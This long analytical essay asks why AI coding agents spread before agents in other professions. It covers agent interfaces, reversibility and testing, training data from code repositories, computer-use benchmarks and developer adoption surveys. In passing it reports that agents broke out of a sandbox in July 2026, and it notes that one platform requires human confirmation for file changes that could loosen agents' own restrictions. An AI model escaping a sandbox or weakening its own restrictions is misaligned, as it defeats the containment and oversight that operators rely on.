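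Lawyers are better equipped for agents than Karpathy's argument suggests, because contracts are text and a redline is a diff. If text and diffs were enough, agents should have spread to contract work soon after coding, but legal teams have been among the slower users. Lawyers mainly lack tools that respond to an edit with new information, as a programmer's tools do. A trial balance gives accountants a little of this feedback, but it won't catch an expense entered in the wrong account.

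The argument from text and tools therefore depends partly on the argument from tests. It is still a separate argument, because much of the feedback an agent uses comes from other sources, such as a search that finds nothing, a compiler error, or a crash at startup.

### How much the interface matters

An agent's interface consists of the commands it can give and the format of the results it gets back. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared interfaces using the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 300 SWE-bench problems. When the model was given some likely files and had to write a repair in one attempt, it solved 8 problems. With an ordinary command line, which let it look around and try things, it solved 33. With commands designed for a language model, it solved 54.

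The special commands were simple. One displayed 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers. Searches returned up to 50 results, or a message to narrow the search if there were more. Another command replaced a range of lines and showed the result. If the edit contained an obvious syntax error, the software discarded it and displayed the reason.

Yang and colleagues then tested changes to parts of the design. Without the edit command, the model solved 31 problems. When it saw whole files instead of 100 lines at a time, it solved 38, probably because irrelevant text distracts a model and uses up its limited input. With a search that showed matches one by one, as many editors do for people, the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget. It solved 36 problems that way, compared with 47 when it had no special search command. With only 300 problems, the gap between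 36 and 47 could be chance. The rise from 8 to 33 to 54 is much less likely to be, and the biggest relative gain, from 8 to 33, came from letting the model interact with the repository.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) summarizes the several directions that later systems took. Agentless replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair, and got competitive results. By contrast, mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a plain command line and leaves it to combine the commands. Better models probably make fewer of the mistakes that the special commands guarded against.

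This helps explain the timing, since it suggests that models had become good enough to use the ordinary command line without much help. Programmers could therefore adopt agents without waiting for anyone to redesign their software. Office programs built around a mouse had no comparable interface for agents to use. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should now rebuild ordinary software so that agents can call it directly, and treats special interfaces such as SWE-agent's as a stopgap.

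The software around a model can still change its results a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI says its version changed two settings to match real use better, and that neither change was specific to the benchmark.

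### Mistakes that cost little until release

Suppose the agent misunderstands the complaint and makes all delivery free. If the change is still in a container, it does no harm, because the programmer can throw the container away. If a colleague has already merged the change, version control can restore the earlier code in a minute or so. Once the shop has released the change, it loses a delivery fee on every small order until somebody notices, and restoring the code stops further losses but doesn't recover those fees.

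*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, calls software actions "consequential yet unusually inspectable" for these reasons. It also notes that the protection is incomplete, since an agent that installs outside software or has internet access is more exposed to attack, and a plausible diff can introduce a security weakness that no test covers. Reading can also do permanent damage, because a leaked password can't be made secret again. Sandboxes can fail too, as one did when agents broke out of it in July 2026.

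Other office work can also be undone up to a point. A lawyer can discard a draft contract, and an accountant can cancel a payment before it leaves the bank. But programmers have the advantage of being able to test what their work does while they can still undo it. A contract isn't tested in practice until both sides have signed it, whereas an agent working on an online shop's software can place a thousand test orders before the shop takes a real one.

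This may be why programmers can supervise agents loosely. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in, which is sensible only if a bad step is easy to undo. Anthropic suggests that this shift may be slower in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

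In the same study, Anthropic sampled nearly one million tool calls from its API, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude judged each call separately, based on the conversation up to that point and not what followed, and some of the calls may have been simulations with no real consequences.

A low rate of irreversible actions per call can also mean a fairly high rate per task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of including at least one irreversible call. This is only an illustration, since real calls aren't independent and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain tasks, but it shows why 0.8% can't be read as the share of delegated jobs that carry a permanent risk.

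The figure is even weaker evidence that coding agents make fewer permanent mistakes than other agents, because it covers all fields together. About half the calls were in software engineering, so even if every irreversible call had come from the other half, the rate there would have been only about 1.6%. The rate in other fields may be low because people delegated the reversible parts of their jobs, or because those fields are less dangerous than they seem.

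### The codebase as a written memory

Patel suggested a further advantage in an early 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. New employees often contribute little at first and become valuable as they learn how the organization works. AI models don't learn on the job in this way. Patel thought coding had progressed so fast because the codebase, all the code of a project, acts as an "external scaffold of memory". He didn't know how many other jobs had one.

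Amodei largely agreed, but drew a more optimistic conclusion. An engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, whereas a model can read it into its context, the text it can consider at one time, and start work. He added that lack of experience at a user's company isn't high on the list of complaints about Claude Code. On this view, reading can replace months of learning on the job wherever the necessary knowledge is available in writing.

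A codebase is a particularly complete written record because the computer has to run the program from it. Every rule the shop's software follows, including the forgotten second copy of the delivery rule, must be somewhere in the code or in the data and services it uses. Law firms also have huge written records, but these may not include a partner's knowledge of which client never reads past the first page, and nothing visibly breaks when that knowledge is missing.

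A codebase is a much less reliable record of why the program works as it does. The repository's history may show who gave the invoice page its own delivery rule and when, but if the reason was a rush before Christmas, perhaps nobody wrote it down. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working in repositories they knew well, were about 20% less productive with AI tools, although they felt more productive. Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous. The study's result has several possible explanations, including the weaker models of the time, but it fits the idea that people who know a project well have knowledge that a model can't read.

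Agents are also limited by the size of their context. Amodei put it at about a million tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person days or weeks to read. An agent has to search a larger codebase selectively, and its own work also takes up space in the context. OpenAI says that earlier models dealt with this by summarizing long sessions, and that each summary could lose details such as why an attempted fix had failed. The codebase usually doesn't record failed attempts either. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier work.

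### Choosing clips from a transcript

Patel had given Karpathy a counterexample. He had tried to get models to rewrite transcripts of his interviews and pick out the best clips. The input and output were both plain language, which should suit a language model perfectly, but the results were poor even when he supplied good examples. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried many times to get models to write good flashcards for memorizing material, even training them further on examples, but the cards never satisfied him. Karpathy answered that code is more structured than ordinary prose, and that easy access to text doesn't make every text task trivial. But he conceded, "I don't know that I have a very good answer."

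These are two people's experiences with the models of 2025, and Patel admitted that he hadn't tried everything. By early 2026 he thought that models might do a seven-out-of-ten job on clips. Clip selection is still a good test of Karpathy's argument because it has most of the features he relied on. The transcript is text, two timestamps specify a clip, and an editor can discard a bad choice before publication without harm. If models still selected clips badly, text and undoable steps can't be sufficient.

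Choosing a clip differs from fixing the delivery bug in two ways. A dull clip produces no error message, so the agent has nothing to react to until an audience sees it. The knowledge needed to choose well is also mostly unwritten. Patel's human editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he complained that he had no comparable way to help a model improve. Programming involves plenty of unwritten taste too, but a lot of useful programming, including most bug fixes, can be done without it.

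Amodei thought that a future model could work out Patel's taste by looking through his past interviews, the edit history and what people posted about the show, and by asking him questions. He said the model would need general control of a computer screen to do this, and that unreliable screen control was one of the things holding back wider use of AI.

### Agents that work through a screen

If coding came first because models could only handle text, its lead should shrink as models learn to operate graphical software. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy tried to build an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages. He now thinks the project came far too early. An agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, and his had no language model to help it interpret the pages.

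Current agents can do most simple jobs on a screen by looking at screenshots and responding with clicks and keystrokes. The usual benchmark has been OSWorld, a set of 369 short tasks in real desktop programs. Zhu and Cai report that in the original 2024 study, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. On a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the leading agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August.

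A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, but the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts, matching an order across an email account and a bank account, and taking the employee's details from an earlier report. It must also respond to an email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency.

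The benchmark has two scores. The strict score is the share of tasks the agent completes in full. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. A claim with the right amount but the wrong employee number would get a good partial score, even though the finance department would send it back.

| Agent | Completed in full | Partial score | Account |
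|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |

The later results come from the developers, and two are hard to compare with the rest. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra only on the tasks that work without the internet. Even so, agents have clearly improved a lot since the middle of 2026, but they still fail to finish most of these jobs. Slowness is no longer the main problem, since GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations.

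Agents also do reasonably well on specialist software. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Agents' Last Exam has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, which agents can attempt through both the screen and the command line. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. But desktop agents often don't use text-based tools when they have them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a version of OSWorld with such tools, where even strong models used them on only 36.3% of tasks.

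The failures on OSWorld 2.0 show coding's advantage more clearly than the scores do. Opus 4.8 and the other agents in the original study were good at individual actions, including clicking and writing code, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. Coding agents can be careless too, but their tools catch some of their mistakes. In the delivery example, the failed invoice test exposed the second copy of the rule, whether or not the agent had thought to look for one. An expense system, by contrast, may accept a claim with the wrong employee number without warning.

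## The case that programmers had left the best record of their work

An agent has to know how to program before it can use a command line or a failing test. Models learned this largely from work that programmers had published. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "rich training data" among five reasons why AI companies concentrated on software. It calls repositories, issues and commit histories "one of the most extensive and well-structured datasets of any knowledge-work domain". An issue is a bug report or request posted on a project's page, and a commit is a saved change with a short message about it.

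Hassan and colleagues note that researchers have mined software repositories for decades, though they don't compare this record with those of other professions. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes an earlier dataset that covers 96 features of each of 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects. Other researchers have found that the tone of a pull request's discussion correlates with whether the project accepts it. Outsiders can rarely study a profession's everyday disagreements in such detail.

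### How much code there is

Software Heritage, a nonprofit that archives public source code, held about 4 billion files and 943 million commits in February 2018, according to *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019). Its *Annual Report* (2024) lists 22.4 billion files and 4.7 billion commits, and by March 2026 the archive held 28 billion files (Software Heritage, 2026). Some of this growth may come from wider collecting rather than new programming.

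Developers can download ready-made collections of code to train a model. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, contains over 110 terabytes of code from 224 million GitHub repositories. After removing near-copies and junk, Hugging Face was left with 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with 550 billion tokens in the previous version. This ninefold increase overstates how much more code programmers wrote in the two years between versions. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug had made the previous version discard more files than intended, and the raw collection grew only from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes. Much of the code is also simple. The few repositories in Hugging Face's preview include a calculator and a practice navigation bar.

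The share of code in pretraining varies widely among the models whose developers disclose it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that code made up 35.5% of 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists lower shares for the first training stage of three other open models: 12.0% for SmolLM3, 7.1% for OLMo 3 and 6.1% for Marin. The companies behind the leading models don't publish comparable figures.

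Beam's developers had 5.5 trillion distinct tokens of English web text and 3.6 trillion of code. They repeated the code 2.3 times on average and the web text only 1.5 times, so code's large share of the training data was partly a choice. Some developers now generate more code to train on. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set for which a data company generated about 800 billion tokens of artificial code. Ordinary prose is more plentiful than code, so the amount of text can't be what sets programming apart.

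### One issue and its fix

The record's more distinctive feature is that it links a request to the work that followed. Suppose the shop's software were a public project on GitHub and the customer's complaint about the delivery charge an issue there. A programmer opens a pull request that changes `>` to `>=` on the checkout page. A reviewer replies that the invoice has its own copy of the rule. The programmer corrects that copy too and adds a test for an order of exactly 50 euros, and the reviewer merges the change.

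Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, turned such histories into training text for an open coding model. Their format starts with the title, the description and the original code, usually just the part that changes and some lines around it. The first diff, the reviewers' comments and the revised diff follow in that order, and a marker at the end shows whether the project merged the change. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training on pull requests, also puts the issue at the start if there is one.

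In pretraining, a model learns to predict each piece of text from what comes before it, so each part of this history gives it practice at something different:

| Part of the record | In the delivery example | What predicting it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | "I was charged for delivery on a 50-euro order" | How users describe a fault without knowing its cause |
| First diff | `>` becomes `>=` on the checkout page | Getting from a complaint to a change in the code |
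| Review | "The invoice has its own copy of this rule" | Spotting what a plausible repair has missed |
| Second diff | The invoice correction and a new test | Responding to an objection |
| Outcome | Merged | Telling acceptable work from unacceptable work |

The last row is weaker than it looks. Lozhkov and colleagues kept only pull requests that reviewers had approved or merged, and *daVinci-Dev* used only merged ones, so their training data contained few examples of rejected work. If the shop later reversed the repair because it broke something, the reversal would usually appear in a separate pull request.

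The record also leaves out most of how programmers work out what to change. *daVinci-Dev* notes that commits show which files a programmer changed, but not how she found them, what else she read, or how a failed test altered her plan. The delivery history would not show the agent-like part of the job, such as searching every file for the word "delivery". Commit messages can be useless as explanations, since many say only "fix" or "update". The study used Qwen3-235B, a large model, to rewrite these messages and summarize each pull request.

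Before 2025, open collections made little use of the linked histories. Lozhkov and colleagues gathered about 300 million pull requests but kept only 3.3 million after filtering and sampling. Pull requests and issues made up about 31 billion tokens, a little over 3% of their data, which also included 775 billion tokens of source code. The Stack v3 contains only a snapshot of each repository from August 2025, with no issues, pull requests or past versions. Models trained on these collections learned mostly from finished programs.

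### Records in other professions

Many other professions also keep linked records of their work, but outsiders can see much less of them.

| Record | What outsiders can usually read | What is missing or private |
|---|---|---|
| Public software project | Issues, successive changes, reviews and decisions | How the programmer found the fault |
| Court case | The opinion, often both sides' filings, and the result of any appeal | Drafts, advice to clients and most settlements |
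| Medical record | Almost nothing, apart from anonymized collections for research | Symptoms, test results, treatment and what happened next |
| Company accounts | Yearly totals, explanatory notes and the auditor's opinion | Invoices, corrections and arguments over how to treat an item |

Among other professions' records, court cases are the most like pull requests. A claim resembles an issue, the other side raises objections, and an appeal can publicly reverse the result. But most legal work is contracts and advice that never reach a court. Judges also write polished opinions to justify decisions they have already made, whereas a pull request can preserve the faulty first attempt.

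Medical records are private, but they may be better than repositories in one respect, because a hospital often records what happened to the patient after each treatment. Anyone can read a company's published accounts, but the thousands of small decisions behind them stay inside the company. A hospital or an accounting firm could train a model on its own files, but an AI company cannot simply download those files as it can download public code from GitHub.

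Most commercial software is private, and public projects over-represent hobbyists and students. But a large minority of professional programmers also chose to work in the open, which gave coding an advantage over other fields. The training data that AI developers share with one another reflects this difference. *Motif 3* (2026) lists the parts of a public pretraining collection from the chip company Nvidia, which include four releases of code and one of legal text, although these counts don't measure the size of the releases.

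### What code adds to a model

Extra training on code clearly improves coding, as Codex's lead over GPT-3 showed in 2021. It is harder to tell whether the linked histories improve it further than ordinary code does.

*daVinci-Dev* offers some of the best evidence. The experiment used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained one copy of each on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests. It then trained every copy on recordings of coding agents at work and tested each model on SWE-bench Verified. There were two sets of recordings, a small public one and one over six times larger that contained only attempts that had passed the tests.

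| Model and recordings | Without pull requests | With pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, small set | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Smaller model, larger set | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Larger model, small set | 38.0% | 46.4% |
| Larger model, larger set | 56.6% | 58.2% |

The pull requests helped a good deal when the recordings were weak. With better recordings, the gain shrank to between one and two points, which could be chance on a benchmark of 500 problems. Good recordings of an agent at work seem able to replace much of what a model learns from the pull requests.

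Even the larger gains don't prove that the links between issue, change and review matter. The comparison models got no extra training in place of the pull requests, so 68.6 billion tokens of ordinary code might have helped just as much. Some of the benefit may have come from the summaries that Qwen3-235B wrote. A fairer test would train the comparison models on the same code with the histories scrambled or removed.

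The evidence that code improves other kinds of reasoning is mixed. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that studies from 2023 and 2024 found consistent gains across tasks and model sizes. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) cites an older experiment in which code in pretraining helped with mathematics and with translating sentences into formal instructions.

Results from newer studies are more mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score better on a science test and a test of social situations but worse on physical reasoning, perhaps because programs seldom describe physical objects. At one billion parameters, the share of code had correlations of −0.53 and −0.68 with scores on two tests of how sentences relate to each other. With nine mixtures, a correlation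 must be stronger than about ±0.67 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, so only the second qualifies, and only narrowly. The study had no mixture without code, and according to the paper, results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) examined a later stage of training, using sets of 8,087 examples. Code often improved reasoning more than ordinary text did, though not for every model or test. Moderately complex programs tended to work best. In *daVinci-Dev*, a mixture of pull requests and agent recordings raised the larger Qwen model's score on short programming problems from 64.3% to 76.7%, but raised its scores on three science tests by only 0.4 to 1.6 points.

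A general improvement in reasoning would be a poor explanation for coding's lead, because it would help with legal and accounting work too. The much larger gains on programming itself could have put coding ahead.

### Most of this data existed in 2021

The main objection to the argument from data is that the data was available years before coding agents were. GitHub's *Making open source data more available* (2016) announced a searchable public collection of 2.8 million repositories and 145 million commits, five years before Copilot. By 2018 Software Heritage had nearly a billion commits. Models trained on public code in 2021 could complete a line or write a short function, but they could not take a bug report and fix the bug unsupervised. Finished programs are ideal for learning to complete code, because completion means predicting the next line, but they contain far less about how to investigate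 a fault.

The best reply is that the old data gave models their first successes, and reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen without them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Kimi-Dev*, while training an open coding model at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They first set aside every task that the model had failed in all 16 attempts, then brought such tasks back once it had improved. If a model's chance of solving a task rises from 2% to 10%, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from about 28% to 81%. A modest improvement from pretraining can therefore make many more tasks usable, even if the model is still far too unreliable for a programmer to trust.

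*Kimi-Dev* also suggests that developers had not yet made full use of the old records. Before reinforcement learning, its developers trained the model on about 150 billion tokens built from issues and pull requests, some of them artificial, and its scores rose as they increased the amount from 50 to 100 to 150 billion. That is several times what Lozhkov and colleagues had used a year and a half earlier. So although the histories were available in 2021, training on them at this scale may have been new. This doesn't settle the timing, because *Kimi-Dev* appeared seven months after Claude Code, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't reveal when they began to use such data.

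The data was clearly not enough by itself, since years of public code led only to code completion. Some large body of code was very probably necessary, because tests can't reward a model that can't write a working function. The linked histories are the most unusual part of the record, but the case that they were necessary is weaker. *daVinci-Dev*'s larger model reached 56.6% without any extra training on them, although its original pretraining may have included some.

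Agents are also starting to produce the kind of record that programmers never left. *daVinci-Dev* ran an existing agent on real repositories and saved about 74,000 attempts, including the searches, error messages and wrong turns. Only a quarter passed the tests, but the study also found uses for the failures. Human records probably mattered most in making the first such agents possible.

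## The case that programmers were the readiest users

Data, tests and tools can explain how AI companies built good coding agents, but people still had to start using them. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the "biggest cause" of the growth in coding was that programmers and coding start-ups are fast adopters who understand the technology well. He added that programmers are socially and technically close to the people who develop the models.

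Malik (2025), in *Why AI Disrupts Software First*, quoted these remarks to explain why AI was disrupting software before other industries. Amodei made them on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Malik left out a qualification that appears in the full transcript. Before giving his theory, Amodei set aside two other causes, that Anthropic "focused on coding" and that "the models are good at coding". It is therefore unclear whether he ranked adoption above the models' ability or only above the remaining causes.

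Amodei argued that in every field, models could already do far more than companies use them for. The head of a bank often understands this, he said, but the bank may have 100,000 employees who specialize in banking and know little about AI. Programmers react much faster. Within two hours of Claude Code's release, he said, somebody had tried thousands of things with it and connected it to other software.

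Amodei sells these models, so he has an interest in telling a bank that the technology is ready and the bank is behind. But he also assumes in his forecasts that adoption lags behind the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects AI to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years because its abilities will take time to spread.

His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had described a different pattern a year earlier in *AI for traditional industries* (2024), a clip from STVP, a Stanford entrepreneurship programme. She said that very large companies were surprisingly among Anthropic's earliest customers, and named insurance, healthcare and legal services. Both accounts can be true if a company's leaders sign a contract long before most of its employees change how they work.

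### What makes a user ready

A programmer can often install a coding agent in minutes without asking anyone to buy it, but at a large company she may need approval. Programmers at start-ups and large companies have similar skills and tools, so a difference in how fast they adopt agents would suggest that approval matters. Anthropic (2025) looked for such a difference in 500,000 coding conversations from April 2025, and estimated that 33% of the Claude Code conversations were for start-up work.

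The study gives large companies' share as 13% in its summary but 23.8% in its main text. The main text implies that start-ups made up about 13% of coding conversations on Anthropic's ordinary chatbot, so the summary may have mixed up the two figures. Start-ups have a larger share either way, although they presumably employ far fewer programmers. But Claude had to guess what kind of project each conversation served, and the sample left out Anthropic's business plans, which large companies are more likely to use.

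Programmers can also judge an agent's work and repair it. Anthropic studied a sample of 500,000 occasions when people interrupted Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct it or supply missing technical information. In another 7%, people wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the program by hand.

This ability matters, but people in other professions have it too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude estimated each user's occupation and how well they understood the task. It counted a session as a "verified success" if it judged that the user had reached their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs.

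Understanding the task made a bigger difference. Across all kinds of session, novices achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least an intermediate understanding. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up before any code was written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could still count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

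If understanding the task is what counts, lawyers should be well placed to supervise agents that do legal work. The study can't confirm this, because it mostly covers people using a coding tool, and the lawyers who chose to try one were probably more technical than most. But it suggests that programmers' ability to judge and repair code is an ordinary kind of professional knowledge.

Programmers can build add-ons for agents more easily than people in other professions can. An agent is software, so a programmer could write a short script that lets it look up test invoices. A lawyer who wants an agent to search her firm's document system usually has to ask the IT department or wait for a supplier. Coding agents may reduce this advantage, since a lawyer can now ask one to write such a script.

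Programmers also rarely need a professional licence, whereas lawyers, doctors and auditors usually do. A lawyer can have an agent draft a contract, but she remains responsible for the result and could lose her licence over a serious mistake. Licensing can't explain much of coding's lead, however, because salespeople and online retailers don't need a licence either, and sales and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's February 2026 study.

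### Programmers use tools they don't trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys its users every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Yet its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%.

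Programmers were more cautious about agents. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, a news report on the 2025 survey, says only 14% used agents daily and 38% had no plans to use them. These results came out about a week before Amodei called programmers fast adopters.

Use then grew quickly, as a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April 2026 found. The figures come from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026):

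| Answer | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI agents at work | 31% | 59% |
| Uses them daily | 14% | 37% |
| Uses no AI tools at all | 14% | 21% |
| Strongly agrees that accuracy is a barrier | 57% | 47% |
| Strongly agrees that security is a barrier | 56% | 44% |

The rise in people who use no AI is odd, and may only mean that different people answered. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents to the annual surveys choose to take part and aren't a random sample of programmers. The near-doubling in agent use is probably too large for this to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

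Even in 2026, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. Many programmers adopted agents without trusting them, which makes sense if they can easily check the results. So their readiness depends partly on having tests and being able to undo changes. A programmer who had to check every fix as slowly as a lawyer checks a contract might be much less keen.

Programmers' use of ordinary chatbots fits this explanation. Anthropic compared conversations about software with other conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot. People doing software work were 18 percentage points more likely to go back and forth with Claude while it did the task, for example by pasting in an error message, and 11 points less likely to hand over a whole task with little further involvement. So programmers seem to have been more persistent than other users, but not more willing to leave the AI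 to work alone.

Adoption also varied among technical workers. In the April 2026 survey, 52% of software architects, 50% of senior executives, 40% of full-stack developers and 28% of academic researchers used agents daily. By industry, daily use was 55% in fintech, which is made up largely of newer financial technology companies, and 31% in banking. Both industries handle money, so the gap fits Amodei's claim that older organizations adopt more slowly. But the groups may be small. If 60 people in fintech answered, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

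Like coding's other lasting advantages, readiness can't explain the timing by itself, but it may explain why agents spread so fast once they worked.

### Approval habits and unused ability

New Claude Code users use automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Anthropic sees this rise as a gradual build-up of trust. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code can only read files by default and must ask before it edits them or runs commands. Part of the rise may therefore reflect some new users taking time to change that setting. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the tool early, leaving a more trusting group.

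People also supervised complicated work less closely. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

Anthropic concludes that models could work with more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with use of Claude Code, where only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

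This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because METR's horizon measures human working time and Claude usually works several times faster. METR's tests also had no user to interrupt the agent and no real consequences if it failed. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but still thinks people use less autonomy than the models can handle.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. Both companies, like Anthropic, have an interest in this conclusion. The main evidence for the overhang Anthropic describes comes from coding, so it can't show that models have similar unused ability in law or accounting. If even programmers, the readiest users, don't use all of what models can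 do, lack of readiness may be a weaker explanation for the gap between coding and other work.

### What a mistake costs

Programmers may also be readier to use agents because a failed draft usually costs them little, whereas a wrong court filing can lose a case and a wrong dose can kill a patient. Delegating a task is worthwhile if

time saved > time spent checking + (chance of a missed mistake × cost of that mistake)

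Suppose the delivery bug would take the programmer an hour to fix herself. Checking the agent's repair takes 10 minutes, and there is a 2% chance that she misses a mistake that takes five hours to put right. The expected cost of a missed mistake is 6 minutes, so she spends 16 minutes to save 60. If the mistake would cost 500 hours instead, its expected cost rises to 600 minutes. Delegation would then make sense only if her chance of missing a mistake were below one in 600. (This ignores mistakes she might have made herself.)

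A lawyer can discard a bad draft too, so what matters most is how easily she can find mistakes before she files it. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Amodei described work with the drug company Novo Nordisk on clinical study reports, which present the results of drug trials. These reports normally took about nine weeks to write, but Claude produced one in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it. Checking took up almost all of the new total, which was still far less than nine weeks.

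Amodei also pointed out that AI mistakes can be hard to spot. A customer service worker who slurs his words gives the caller a reason to doubt him, but a model sounds just as coherent when it is wrong. This makes checking slower even if the model makes fewer mistakes than a person.

Some software mistakes also do serious harm, so we can test whether that risk keeps programmers from using agents. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10. Releasing fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 on average, the same as responding to fire emergencies and giving fire safety information. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4. People were evidently using agents on live software, although the ratings don't show how often, or whether somebody approved each release.

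Technical users do add controls where mistakes would be serious. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform on which agents can edit a user's project files without asking. They need the user's confirmation to submit a workflow (a set of computing jobs) or to change most other files, since changing those files could loosen the agents' own restrictions. The developers haven't put any type of action on autopilot. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 60% of respondents prevented agents from making system changes without approval.

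Safety-critical software, such as the program inside a pacemaker, would be a better test. Its programmers have repositories and test suites, but a mistake could kill someone. If the potential harm from mistakes slows adoption, they should use agents less than people who build shopping websites. Stack Overflow's figures by industry come closest to this comparison. They show daily use at 36% in healthcare and 44% in software development, but programmers in healthcare may work on software that isn't safety-critical, such as an appointment website.

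On this evidence, the risk of serious mistakes affects how much autonomy people give agents more clearly than whether they use agents at all. The same could be true in law or medicine, where an agent could prepare a document for a professional to check and sign.

### Is slow adoption an excuse?

In his early 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel called diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, "cope". He meant that people blame slow adoption when a model can't do the job. Companies go to great trouble to hire people, he argued, and would adopt agents just as readily if agents could do the work. An agent should be easier to take on than a person because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes. A new employee may also turn out to be worse than expected, whereas a company can make as many copies as it likes of a model it has already vetted.

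Amodei replied that Claude Code was spreading much faster than business software normally does, but that large companies still needed legal approval and security and compliance checks. Their senior managers also have to justify spending perhaps $50 million on it, then explain to the managers below them how 3,000 programmers will start using it. Individual programmers and young start-ups therefore adopt a new tool many months before a large food company does.

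Patel accepted that this could slow adoption slightly, and Amodei agreed that current models were far from able to do everything. They disagreed about how much of the gap slow adoption could explain.

Amodei's example supports only a narrow version of his claim. It compares programmers at small companies with programmers at large ones, and suggests that company procedures delay adoption by months. It doesn't show whether an agent could do the food company's accounts. Asked in the Cheeky Pint interview when people could give an AI their financial records and have it do their taxes, he had said that the models of the time could attempt it but would make too many mistakes.

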